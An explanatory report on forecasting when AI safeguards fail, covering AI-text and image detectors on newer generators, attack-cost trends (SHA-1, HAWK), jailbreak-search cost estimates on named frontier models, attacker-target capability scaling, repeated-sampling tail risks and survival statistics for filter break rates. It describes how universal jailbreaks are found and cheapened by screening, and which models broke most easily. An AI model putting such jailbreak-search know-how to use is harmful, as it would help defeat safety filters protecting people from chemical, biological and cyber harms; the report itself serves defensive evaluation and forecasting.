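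Suppose Goedecke gives the event a 5% chance and an optimist gives it 30%. If no watermark passes, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.09, so Goedecke does slightly better. If one passes, the scores are 0.90 and 0.49, and his confidence leaves him with a much worse score. One result would not show who forecasts better, but asking the same question about 2028, 2029 and 2030 would turn "always" into claims that people could check each year.

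A yes-or-no forecast can turn out right or wrong because of a small difference in timing. In Steinhardt's contest, the MATH result of 50.3% came out on the day the forecasts were due to be scored, and a day's delay would have made the forecasters look much better. Participants could therefore also give a 90% range for the true positive rate (TPR). A watermark that scored 79% would then count as a near miss, rather than the same failure as one that scored 5%.

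## Testing detectors against models released later

Researchers can estimate how well a detector might work on future models by training it on older generators and testing it on newer ones. Detectors do well in most of these tests but fail badly in a few, and nobody has yet shown how to predict which releases will cause a failure.

### How a release-order test works

The test has five steps:

1. Sort the generators by release date and choose a cutoff.
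2. Train the detector on human work and on output from generators released before the cutoff.
3. Set the threshold so that the detector flags a fixed share, say 1%, of human items it has not seen.
4. Without changing anything, measure the TPR on the next generator.
5. Move the cutoff past that generator, retrain the detector and repeat.

The result is a series of TPRs, one for each release, from which a forecaster can see how often detection fails and how badly.

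The fourth step tests the detector under the conditions of a new generator's release day, when the detector's operator has no samples from that generator. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) does this with AI-made art, training detectors on images from Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1 and testing them on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the threshold unchanged. The prompts for the new images came from human artworks outside the training data, which kept subjects and styles similar. Otherwise, a drop in detection might be due to different subjects rather than the new generator.

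### Why ordinary benchmarks look better

An ordinary benchmark mixes old and new generators, so good results on the old ones can hide failures on the new ones. In *AI-GenBench*, Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for images. They sorted 36 generators from 2017 to 2024 into nine groups of four and retrained their detectors after each group. Each time, they tested the detectors on the groups already seen, on the next group, and on both together.

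Suppose a detector always catches 98% of images from generator groups it has trained on and 50% from the next group. Its combined score, the average across all these groups, is 74% after the first group and 93% after the eighth. The score rises because the average includes more familiar groups, even though the detector is no better at catching images from new generators. In Pellegrini and colleagues' results, the combined score also improved fairly steadily, while the score on the next group dropped sharply at two points.

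Removing some generators from the training data does not show how a detector will perform on later models if other generators from the same period remain. In a test described in *LLMTrace*, researchers removed every model from one developer and then tried to detect that developer's text. They did this separately for DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points. But the detectors could still learn from other developers' models of similar age. Nakajima and Mizuno found that a detector trained only on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of rewrites by Llama 3.3, which dates from the same month. A detector can therefore work on text from an unfamiliar developer and still fail on the next generation of models. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) makes a similar criticism of tests on unseen generators,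 and uses AI-GenBench because it follows release order.

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports the AUROC of five detectors on 33 generators and on the 14 newest, which include GPT-Image-2 and Veo 3. The comparison shows how much a detector's average score can differ from its score on the newest generators. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

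| Detector | All 33 generators | 14 newest | Other 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 0.822 | 0.825 | 0.820 |
| RINE | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.870 |
| B-Free | 0.916 | 0.888 | 0.937 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.915 | 0.856 | 0.958 |
| FOX | 0.961 | 0.934 | 0.981 |

B-Free and DINO-MAC look equally good on the full set, but B-Free is clearly better on the newest generators. SPAI held steady but was the weakest detector throughout. All five detectors used the same training images. The researchers chose the final version of each using a collection that was public by December 2024, before any of the 14 newest generators came out.

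### Tests on images

In *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2023), Epstein, Jain and colleagues ran what Pellegrini and colleagues describe as the first test of this kind. They trained a detector on images from 14 generators released between June 2020 and March 2023, adding one generator at a time. The detector caught at least 96% of the images from each generator it had trained on. On generators it had not yet trained on, its AUROC was often 0.98 or higher, but the share of images it caught varied widely.

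The detector caught only 15% of images from GLIDE, an early OpenAI model, despite a perfect AUROC. It had scored GLIDE's images higher than real ones, but most of those scores were still below the threshold. The detector flagged almost no real images, so the threshold could be lowered. Setting it at an FPR of 1%, as in the third step above, would have required no images from GLIDE and should have caught nearly all of them. A new threshold might not have helped with Adobe's Firefly, the last generator in the series. The detector's accuracy on Firefly was relatively low even after training on the other 13, which Epstein and colleagues took as a sign that Firefly differed substantially from them.

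In Pellegrini and colleagues' larger test, performance dropped most when detectors trained on generators up to June 2022 were tested on a group containing three versions of Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF. There was a smaller drop two groups earlier, on a group that included GLIDE and Latent Diffusion. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on the next group, but an accuracy of only 84%.

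The drop on Stable Diffusion is surprising because the detectors had trained on its close relative, Latent Diffusion, which had been enough for Corvi and colleagues' detector. Pellegrini and colleagues compressed, blurred and resized their test images to imitate sharing online, and this may have erased the traces that both models leave. If so, knowing that a new generator reuses an old design is not enough to predict that detectors will recognise its images once they are shared online.

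### Tests on text

*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 text detectors on 29 versions of models from seven families. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.91 on the March 2024 version of Claude Haiku to 0.65 on the October version. The paper also found that detectors recognised a family's later versions better when their training data included its first version.

Their summary score is less useful for forecasting. It divides a detector's average change in AUROC by one plus the standard deviation of the changes, and multiplies the result by 100. Suppose a model family has four later versions. A detector that loses 0.065 AUROC on each of them scores −6.5, while one that loses 0.26 on a single version and nothing on the rest scores −5.8. The second detector gets the better score, although its sudden collapse could do an operator more harm.

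Stable performance is also of little use if the detector never performed well. When Liu and colleagues ran newer detectors on four of the families, the AUROC of one, RepreGuard, changed by no more than 0.03 within any family, but its average AUROC never exceeded 0.67.

Nakajima and Mizuno followed all five steps. Their detectors still worked on 18 of 20 new versions but performed far worse on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. Adding other companies' models to the training data made almost no difference for GPT-5. A detector trained on all 11 earlier versions in the study caught 26.7% of GPT-5's rewrites, compared with 26.6% for one trained only on OpenAI's versions.

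A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but 22 detectors run together, one for each earlier version from any company, caught 82%. Some older models from other companies evidently wrote more like Muse-Glimmer than Meta's own did. Running so many detectors at once also made the false positive rate much higher.

### Vocabulary distance as a warning sign

If two models favour the same words, a detector trained on one may recognise the other. Nakajima and Mizuno tested this idea with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far apart two sets of word frequencies are. For frequencies P and Q with average M = ½(P + Q), it is

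JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: D(P‖M) is the sum, over all words, of P × log₂(P/M). JSD is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two sets have no words in common.

Suppose two models use only three words between them:

| | "show" | "find" | "reveal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model (P) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| New model (Q) | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Average (M) | 50% | 25% | 25% |

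For the old model, "show" adds nothing to D because its frequency equals the average, and "find" adds 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5. The new model's total is also 0.5, all from "reveal", so JSD is 0.5. If the new model had kept both old words but used "show" 60% of the time and "find" 40%, JSD would be about 0.007. JSD therefore rises much more when a model replaces words than when it slightly changes how often it uses them.

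Nakajima and Mizuno calculated JSD for all 253 pairs of their 23 model versions. They compared it with how well a detector trained on one version in each pair caught the other's rewrites, averaged over both directions. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean detection always got worse as JSD increased. It was −0.92 for versions from the same company and −0.74 for versions from different companies. It weakened to −0.66 and −0.73 when the researchers used other prompts to produce the rewrites.

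GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions that detection failed on, were also the two farthest from their nearest predecessor from the same company. If distance and detection were unrelated, the chance of this match among 20 versions would be 1 in 190.

This is good evidence of a link, but Nakajima and Mizuno point out that it does not establish causation. For example, a new training method could change both a model's vocabulary and its sentence structure, and the detector might be reacting to the structure. They also calculated the distances after all 23 versions had been released, so nobody has yet used JSD to predict a failure. Two collapses are too few to determine how large a distance should trigger an alarm.

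Another practical objection is that measuring JSD requires samples of the new model's text, and anyone who has those can measure the detector's TPR on them directly. Vocabulary distance is most useful for deciding which of many new models to test first, especially when a commercial detector charges for every document. Even then, the operator needs to know which models the detector was trained on. GPT-5's vocabulary was far from that of OpenAI's earlier models, yet the version of Pangram released after GPT-5 easily detected the model's text.

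### Why release date predicts poorly

*LLMTrace* seems to contradict the idea that newer models are harder to detect. The study trained two detectors to find AI-written passages in texts that mix human and AI writing. It scored them with F1, which combines the share of AI passages found with the share of flags that are correct. One detector's F1 rose by 0.109 for each year later a generator was released, while the other's rose by less and the increase was not statistically significant.

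The researchers traced the result to their training data. The oldest generators in the test, such as LLaMA 7B and the Russian model ruGPT, were small open models that were rare in that data, while recent models from OpenAI and Google were common. F1 was about 0.48 for the smallest models and 0.83 for the leading commercial ones, although the first figure rests on only 32 texts. The detectors had also trained on both old and new generators, so the test did not measure how well they detect models released after their training. The researchers warn against reading the result as evidence that newer models are easier to detect, which it does not show.

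The result helps explain why a release date is a weak predictor. Detection depends on how closely a generator resembles those in the detector's training data, and age is only a rough guide to that. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, allowing for the time between releases hardly weakened the link between vocabulary distance and detection, from −0.85 to −0.79. Detectors also have different weaknesses. The two in *LLMTrace* agreed only moderately on which generators were hard to detect, with a rank correlation of 0.40, so one detector's failure on a new model is limited evidence that another will fail.

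### Other signals an operator can watch

**Embedding distance.** An embedding converts a text into a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar numbers. Ren and colleagues found that detectors transfer better between models whose output is similar, such as those in Google's Gemini family. But many embeddings mainly capture meaning, and two models can express the same meaning in very different words. Nakajima and Mizuno used an embedding to check how closely rewrites matched the original abstracts. GPT-5 had the lowest average similarity of all 23 versions, and Muse-Glimmer tied for the highest. They weren't measuring the distance between models, but anyone relying on this similarity score for a warning would have missed at least one of the two collapses in detection.

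**Drift in live traffic.** An operator can track flags and scores without knowing who wrote each text. But a drop in flags can look like a decline in AI use, as in the example of the journal with 10,000 submissions a year. The drop may also be too gradual to notice. If only a tenth of the authors who use AI switched to the new model in the first month, the journal would lose about three of its usual 45 flags. Scores can be more informative than flags, since a cluster just below the threshold might have exposed the problem with GLIDE. But AI text that scores the same as human writing would not form such a cluster.

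Ren and colleagues' adaptive method could provide a second estimate of how much incoming text is AI-generated. If that estimate were much higher than the deployed detector's, the operator would have a reason to investigate. However, the version that starts from known human text could misclassify human writing as AI when human style changes, and the version that starts from known AI text could misclassify a new generator's output as human. Ren and colleagues did not test what happens when human and AI writing change at the same time.

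The most direct check is to plant new text from current models among ordinary submissions and count how many samples the detector catches. Thirty samples are enough to reveal a large drop, since a detector with a true positive rate of 90% should catch about 27 and one with a rate of 26.6% only about eight. Measuring a smaller drop takes more samples. With 400, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points.

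An operator cannot learn from planted samples how well a detector handles models they did not think to include, or texts unlike the samples. Pangram's own test of GPT-5.4 missed the failure that Ren and colleagues found on abstracts, so a journal should plant abstracts and a school should plant essays. The exact prompt may matter less when a failure is severe. Nakajima and Mizuno tried three prompts on 500 abstracts, and whichever prompt they used, detectors trained on earlier versions caught at most 10.2% of GPT-5's rewrites and 15.3% of Muse-Glimmer's. To monitor the false positive rate, an operator also needs to plant recent human writing, which is much harder to obtain.

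### How much warning these tests give

Past tests provide only a rough base rate for predicting detector failures before a model is released. Two collapses in 20 releases suggest that about one new text model in ten will defeat a detector that was not trained on its output. Identifying such a model before release would require early access to it or its output, which the developer could give to companies that make detectors.

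An operator with access to a new model can generate samples on release day and find a severe detector failure within hours. Release-order testing cannot currently do more than this, and it requires someone to run the test. Finding the failure early also does not speed up the repair. Pangram's users waited about two months for the update that fixed detection of GPT-5.4.

When an operator cannot sample a model, such as a privately modified one, the warning comes only after people have started using it. The same is true of disguised text and of images whose traces disappear as people share them. Detectors' decline on misinformation images from X became measurable only after the images had circulated and someone had labelled them.

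A warning can change what an operator does even if it comes on release day. If the detector's false positive rate has not risen, a flag may still be worth investigating. But the lack of a flag is no longer good evidence that a person wrote the text, so a journal that relies on the detector to clear submissions should stop doing so until it has tested an update.

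## Extrapolating the cost of an attack

A safeguard stops protecting against an attacker once defeating it costs less than that attacker will pay. A forecaster can therefore measure the cost of an attack at several dates and extend the trend to estimate when it will fall below the attacker's budget. If an attack costs $100,000 today and the price halves every year, the safeguard will hold off someone with $10,000 for a little over three years, while a government could already afford to break it. Cryptographers have long made such forecasts, and a well-known one from 2012 is now old enough to check.

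### SHA-1: a forecast that held up

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Websites and software once used it to verify digital signatures. This was secure only as long as nobody could find a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint, because a forger could get one file signed and then substitute the other. In October 2012, Schneier's *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* presented an estimate by Intel's Jesse Walker of how much finding a collision would cost in later years.

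The best attack Walker knew of needed about 2^60 SHA-1 operations. Each took about 2^14 processor cycles, for a total of 2^74 cycles. A rented server delivered about 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack would take 2^13 (roughly 8,200) server-years. At about $340 per server-year, that came to $2.77 million. Walker assumed rents would stay the same while servers doubled in speed every 18 months, which would cut the cost by three-quarters every three years. He concluded that organised criminals could afford a collision by 2018 and a university research project by 2021.

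Researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first public collision in 2017. The table compares Walker's curve with later figures.

| Year | Walker's curve | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000–120,000 (researchers' estimate) |
| 2017 | about $275,000 | $110,000–560,000 (rental price of the main part of the actual attack) |
| 2020 | about $69,000 | $11,000 (researchers' estimate) |

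*The curve's values for 2017 and 2020 are interpolations between the years Walker gave.*

The forecast for 2017 was accurate partly because two errors offset each other. The attack took the equivalent of 2^63.1 operations, almost nine times as many as Walker had assumed, but the researchers did most of the work on graphics processors, which were much cheaper for this work than the ordinary servers in his model. Walker had warned that such hardware and better methods could bring the cost down faster. Marc Stevens, who designed the attack, said within days of the 2012 forecast that the true cost might be "significantly lower", according to CWI's *Security guru Schneier* (2012). The other two rows of the table support his view. The 2020 figure comes from Leurent and Peyrin, whose work Vumetric's *Hash snag* (2020) compared with the 2012 forecast.

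A cost curve shows when an attack becomes affordable, which may be well before anyone carries it out. Threatpost's *Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away* reported in 2015 that, according to new research, a collision could be as little as three months away. Nobody produced one until 2017, because someone still had to finish designing the attack and find the computers to run it.

Walker also had the advantage of forecasting after the main breakthrough. Until 2005, the best public method of finding a collision was trial and error, which takes about 2^80 operations, or 2^20 times as many as he assumed. If speed doubles every 18 months, 20 extra doublings take 30 years. A forecaster who extended the hardware trend in 2004 would therefore have expected the price to reach its 2017 level in about 2047.

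### HAWK: a sudden break

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, found a much better attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, it cut the expected number of operations from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. At Walker's rate, faster hardware alone would have taken 39 years to make the same difference.

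Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the lost strength. But larger keys would have removed HAWK's main attraction, its efficiency, so its designers withdrew it from the competition. For users, HAWK had expired even though a repair existed.

The break of HAWK surprised specialists less than a cost curve would suggest. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks "came very close". A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the attack combined well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Someone following the near misses could have become worried about HAWK even though the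 cost of the best complete attack did not change until it collapsed.

Such collapses may become more common as AI makes it easier to search for attacks. In July 2026, researchers released a set of 191 code-breaking tasks for testing AI models. The Hacker News (2026) reported that five models each broke between 6 and 12 of the set's full-strength schemes.

### Which pattern AI safeguards follow

Walker could make a useful forecast because SHA-1 never changed, its best attack was public, and he could count the operations the attack required. Watermarks in images already in circulation and the safety training of released open-weight models are fixed too. The cost of the best known attack on a fixed target should mostly fall, because attackers keep every method they discover. A company can update a jailbreak filter, so the cost of beating it can rise as well as fall.

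However, no AI safeguard has a reliable equivalent of Walker's count of operations. Much of the cost of defeating a safeguard lies in finding a method that works, and a new idea can suddenly cut that cost. Once someone finds a method, others can copy it. A copied jailbreak costs almost nothing to use until the company patches it, and a copied watermark-removal tool costs little to run.

AI safeguards therefore resemble HAWK more than SHA-1. A cost curve can still be useful between breakthroughs, but it requires a consistent way to measure the cost of finding an attack.

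### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 attack techniques, mostly from public sources, for FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* of July 2026. Testers can combine these techniques in more than 100 million ways. The team tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

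Testing every combination on every request would have been expensive, so the researchers tested in three stages. A combination first had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers then tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the area and counted any that succeeded on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
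|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |

The averages of $58 and $278 are the money spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of searching until the first success:

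cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and one combination in 100 works. An attacker who tests every combination on 103 requests, the number the researchers calculated for a reliable check, would spend about $1,030 to find one that works. The attacker could spend less by trying each combination on 8 requests first and continuing only with the promising ones. If one in 20 passes this first test, the average falls to about 13 attempts per combination and the total to about $130. The full formula also raises the estimate when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because they represent fewer separate weaknesses.

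With this screening, the estimates for the areas where the researchers found universal jailbreaks were $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Without the screening, the estimates were roughly 5 to 11 times higher. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried. A forecaster can therefore use this method to compare models or follow one company over time, but the dollar figures aren't comparable with those from a study that assumes a different attacker.

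Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but one may still exist. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. They used this kind of reasoning to calculate, with 95% confidence, that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 per area if a universal jailbreak exists. The same bound applies to Grok and Gemini in biology, the only area where they found no universal jailbreak for either model.

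The bound applies only to the attacks tested. The researchers left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more powerful, and assumed that the attacker already had their software. Experts can also do much better than the random search on which the bound is based. On Gemini, 46% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 1.8% of the random ones. In any case, $14,200 would not be much of an obstacle for a well-funded group.

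Errors in the automatic grading could have hidden some jailbreaks. The grader missed about 24% of the answers that human reviewers considered harmful, so a combination that worked 90% of the time might have scored only 68% and failed the final stage. These errors probably matter little for Claude and GPT, because the reviewers found no successful jailbreaks among 200 answers from earlier versions of those models.

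Attackers can also choose which model to target, so if several could help with the same task, the relevant cost is that of the cheapest one to break. Even if a forecast that Fable's filter will hold until 2028 is correct, a determined person may still be able to get the same help elsewhere.

### The gap between attacker and target

Attack costs also depend on the attacker. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another. The researchers removed the safety training from 22 open models so the models would cooperate, and tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

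Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were generally harder to break. For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line after converting both success rates and exam scores with the logit function, logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The median line was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79,

where the gap is logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score). If the two are equally able, the gap is 0 and the predicted success rate is 31%.

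Panfilov and colleagues forecast how human attackers would fare by assuming that a person would score 89.8%, which has a logit of 2.18. A target that scores 95% has a logit of 2.94, so the gap is −0.77. This makes the right-hand side −2.12 and the predicted success rate 11%. The table repeats the calculation for other pairs.

| Attacker | Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
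|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 89.8% | 80% | 64% |
| Human | 89.8% | 90% | 30% |
| Human | 89.8% | 95% | 11% |
| Best open model in the study | 62% | 80% | 9% |
| Better open model | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| Still better open model | 90% | 80% | 65% |

The first three rows illustrate the forecast that human attackers will become less effective as targets improve. The last three illustrate the risk that an unchanged system will become easier to attack as better open models give attackers stronger tools.

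Events in 2026 offer limited support for the first forecast. The best-defended models have become much harder for human experts to break, but the split on FAR.AI's leaderboard is hard to attribute to general ability, since all four models were their companies' flagships. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which attackers with little skill broke at least 98% of the time, is a clearer counterexample. The median line predicts that a human would do this well only against a target scoring about 37%, far below the 62% that the best open attacker in the 2025 study already scored. The two tests used different requests and methods, but those differences do not easily explain so large a gap.

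The curve's main weakness is that it uses a model's general ability as a stand-in for the strength of its defences. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this and had to exclude four early Llama models, which were much harder to break than expected from their scores. A model can also be harder to break than the curve predicts if its company invests in a separate filter, or easier if the company neglects safety.

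The exam will also become less informative as scores approach 100%. The line predicts a human success rate of 2.3% against a target that scores 98%, and 0.7% against one that scores 99%. A one-point difference, which might come from a few faulty exam questions, would therefore cut the forecast by more than two-thirds. Real people also don't have a fixed score, because they can use the latest AI models.

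The forecast about older systems is easier to test than the one about people. Researchers could run each new open model against the same 2025 systems, without updating them, and see whether success rises along the predicted curve. They would also need to watch for models trained specifically to attack, because a general exam could underestimate their skill.

### More attempts and rare failures

An attacker can also succeed by making more attempts. Panfilov and colleagues cite work by Hughes and colleagues showing that success rates follow a power law in the number of attempts, so the rate after 1,000 attempts can help predict the rate after 100,000.

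The share of requests that a model resists falls more slowly over repeated attempts when some requests are harder than others. If each independent attempt at any request had a 10% chance of success, the model would resist only about one request in 38,000 after 100 attempts. Suppose instead that half the requests have a 10% chance per attempt and half have a 0.1% chance. The model would then resist 67% of requests after 10 attempts, 45% after 100 and 18% after 1,000. Most of the easy requests succeed early, leaving mainly hard ones, so the share falls slowly from then on. With a wide enough range of difficulty, the decline can resemble a power law.

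Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that simply repeating a harmful request can get a harmful answer from some models. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The models' safety ranking also changed as attempts increased, so a test with one attempt per request can identify the wrong model as safer.

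In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict such failures. They estimated the probability *p* that each request would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They then used the ten highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set of requests. They assumed that −ln *p* for the request with the highest *p* follows a power law in the number of requests.

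For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by a quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst of 10,000 will have a 0.6% chance and the worst of 100,000 a 2% chance. A developer could foresee a serious weakness even if every answer in the small test was harmless.

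Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Claude from 2024. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst request were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer could still use the forecasts to judge whether to expect trouble at 100 times the scale of the test.

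Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate very small probabilities with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers in 50 of 500 samples, and the original model would produce each of those answers one-thousandth as often. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original directly would take an average of 10,000 tries to produce one such answer. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it suits developers better than outside testers.

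These methods forecast the results of further attacks of the same kind. Jones and colleagues assumed that later requests would come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers would not adapt. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A person who learns from each refusal soon sends requests outside the range that the small test covered.

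### Where extrapolation goes wrong

Many apparent trends in the effort an attack takes rest on two measurements. For example, the UK AI Security Institute measured a rise in attack time from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between systems released six months apart. Exponential and linear growth both fit two measurements exactly, but they give very different forecasts. After another year, the time would reach about 12,000 hours if it kept multiplying at the same rate, or about 21 hours if it grew by the same number of hours every six months.

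Cheaper tests would provide more data points for extrapolation. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared a new model's answers with those of models that had already been fully tested. Using 50 prompts instead of 2,622, their method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. Almost any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a successful jailbreak, so the method is better suited to choosing which models need a full test than to estimating the cost of a useful jailbreak.

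Because filters are repaired, a jailbreak that cost $58 to find in July may have stopped working by August. The useful measure is therefore the cost of finding a new one after each update. That cost does not always rise. FAR.AI's experts found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for the newer version. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks for the current or previous versions of Claude and GPT, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The cost of finding one could have doubled or halved between versions while staying above the lower bound.

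New methods are the hardest problem, as HAWK showed. A forecaster can allow for them by adding a separate chance of a sudden break. Suppose a curve predicts that a safeguard will last three years, but each year there is also a 15% chance that someone finds a method cheap enough to defeat it at once. The chance that it fails before the curve predicts is then 39%. The forecaster would have to estimate the yearly chance from the history of similar safeguards, which is short for jailbreak filters.

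Near misses can give some warning that a cost curve does not. For a filter, they include a jailbreak that works on most questions but too few to count as universal, or a method that beats one of two classifiers. The UK Institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was a near miss, and it came before FAR.AI's test, which found nothing. If a company published such partial results alongside its successes, forecasters would get an earlier signal, but attackers would also learn where to look.

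## Estimating lifetimes and setting review dates

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a sudden break with the methods engineers and medical statisticians use to estimate lifetimes. These methods work even when many of the items studied have not failed yet. They give very wide ranges for AI safeguards, but they can help operators decide how often to test a safeguard and how quickly they must be able to respond when one breaks.

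### Counting safeguards that have not failed

The hazard rate is the chance that a safeguard fails in the next unit of time or attack effort, given that it has held so far. If the rate is constant at λ per hour, the safeguard has an e^(−λ*t*) chance of surviving *t* hours and lasts 1/λ hours on average. A filter with a hazard rate of one break per 1,000 hours has a 90% chance of surviving 100 hours of attack and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000.

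Suppose red teams test five filters. Three break, after 100, 300 and 800 hours, and two are still holding when their tests stop after 500 and 2,300 hours. The average for the three that broke is 400 hours, which is too low because it ignores the two that held. Statisticians call those two lifetimes censored, because the tests give only a minimum for each. If the hazard rate is constant, the best estimate of the average lifetime is the total hours of testing divided by the number of failures, which here is 4,000/3, or about 1,330 hours.

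The Kaplan–Meier method does not require a constant failure rate. At each failure, it multiplies the estimated chance of survival by the share of filters still under test that did not fail. That share is four of five at 100 hours and three of four at 300. One test stopped at 500 hours without a failure, which left two filters under test, and one of them failed at 800. The estimated chance of lasting beyond 800 hours is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 30%.

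Both methods assume that the censored filters were no more likely to fail than the others. That assumption would be wrong if a company retired a filter because it seemed about to break.

### What a clean record proves

If a safeguard has a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of no failures in *N* hours is e^(−λ*N*), which falls to 5% when λ*N* is about 3. A safeguard that has run for *N* hours without failing therefore has a hazard rate below about 3/*N*, with 95% confidence. Doctors use the same rule for complications, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without a death, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon with 100 such operations could still have a death rate of up to 3%.

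Anthropic's prototype filter held for over 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, so by the rule, the break rate could be as high as one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the 3,700 hours of the later public demo would have produced 3.7 breaks on average. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate of the effort is 4,720 hours, which lowers the limit to one break per 1,570 hours, or about 2.4 in the demo. One participant found a universal jailbreak in the demo. That would be consistent with the prototype's clean record if the filter had been the same, but the demo ran a different version, so the result is not a proper test of the rule.

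If a filter has no recorded breaks, the simplest estimate of its break rate is zero, which is hard to believe for any filter. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) examines how to use earlier knowledge in such cases. For example, a forecaster might count experience with other filters as two breaks in 1,000 hours. Adding 3,000 hours without a break on the new filter gives two breaks in 4,000 hours, or one per 2,000 hours. If the forecaster instead counted the earlier experience as ten breaks in 5,000 hours, the same rate with more weight, the estimate would be one per 800 hours. With so little direct evidence, the result depends heavily on how similar the forecaster thinks the filters are.

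Justifying a long gap between reviews with clean tests also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the chance of a break before the next review is below 10%, an operator needs a clean test about 28 times as long as the attack effort expected in that period. If attackers spend 100 hours a day on a filter, a monthly review would require about 85,000 hours of clean testing, roughly 18 times the effort spent testing the prototype.

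### Attack effort and the calendar

Total effort was similar in the two-month prototype test and the one-week demo, but attackers spent about 80 hours a day on the prototype and about 530 on the demo. If both had a hazard rate of one break per 1,000 hours of attack, the prototype would last 13 days on average and the demo less than two. Saying that a filter has held for a year therefore means little without an estimate of how hard people tried to break it.

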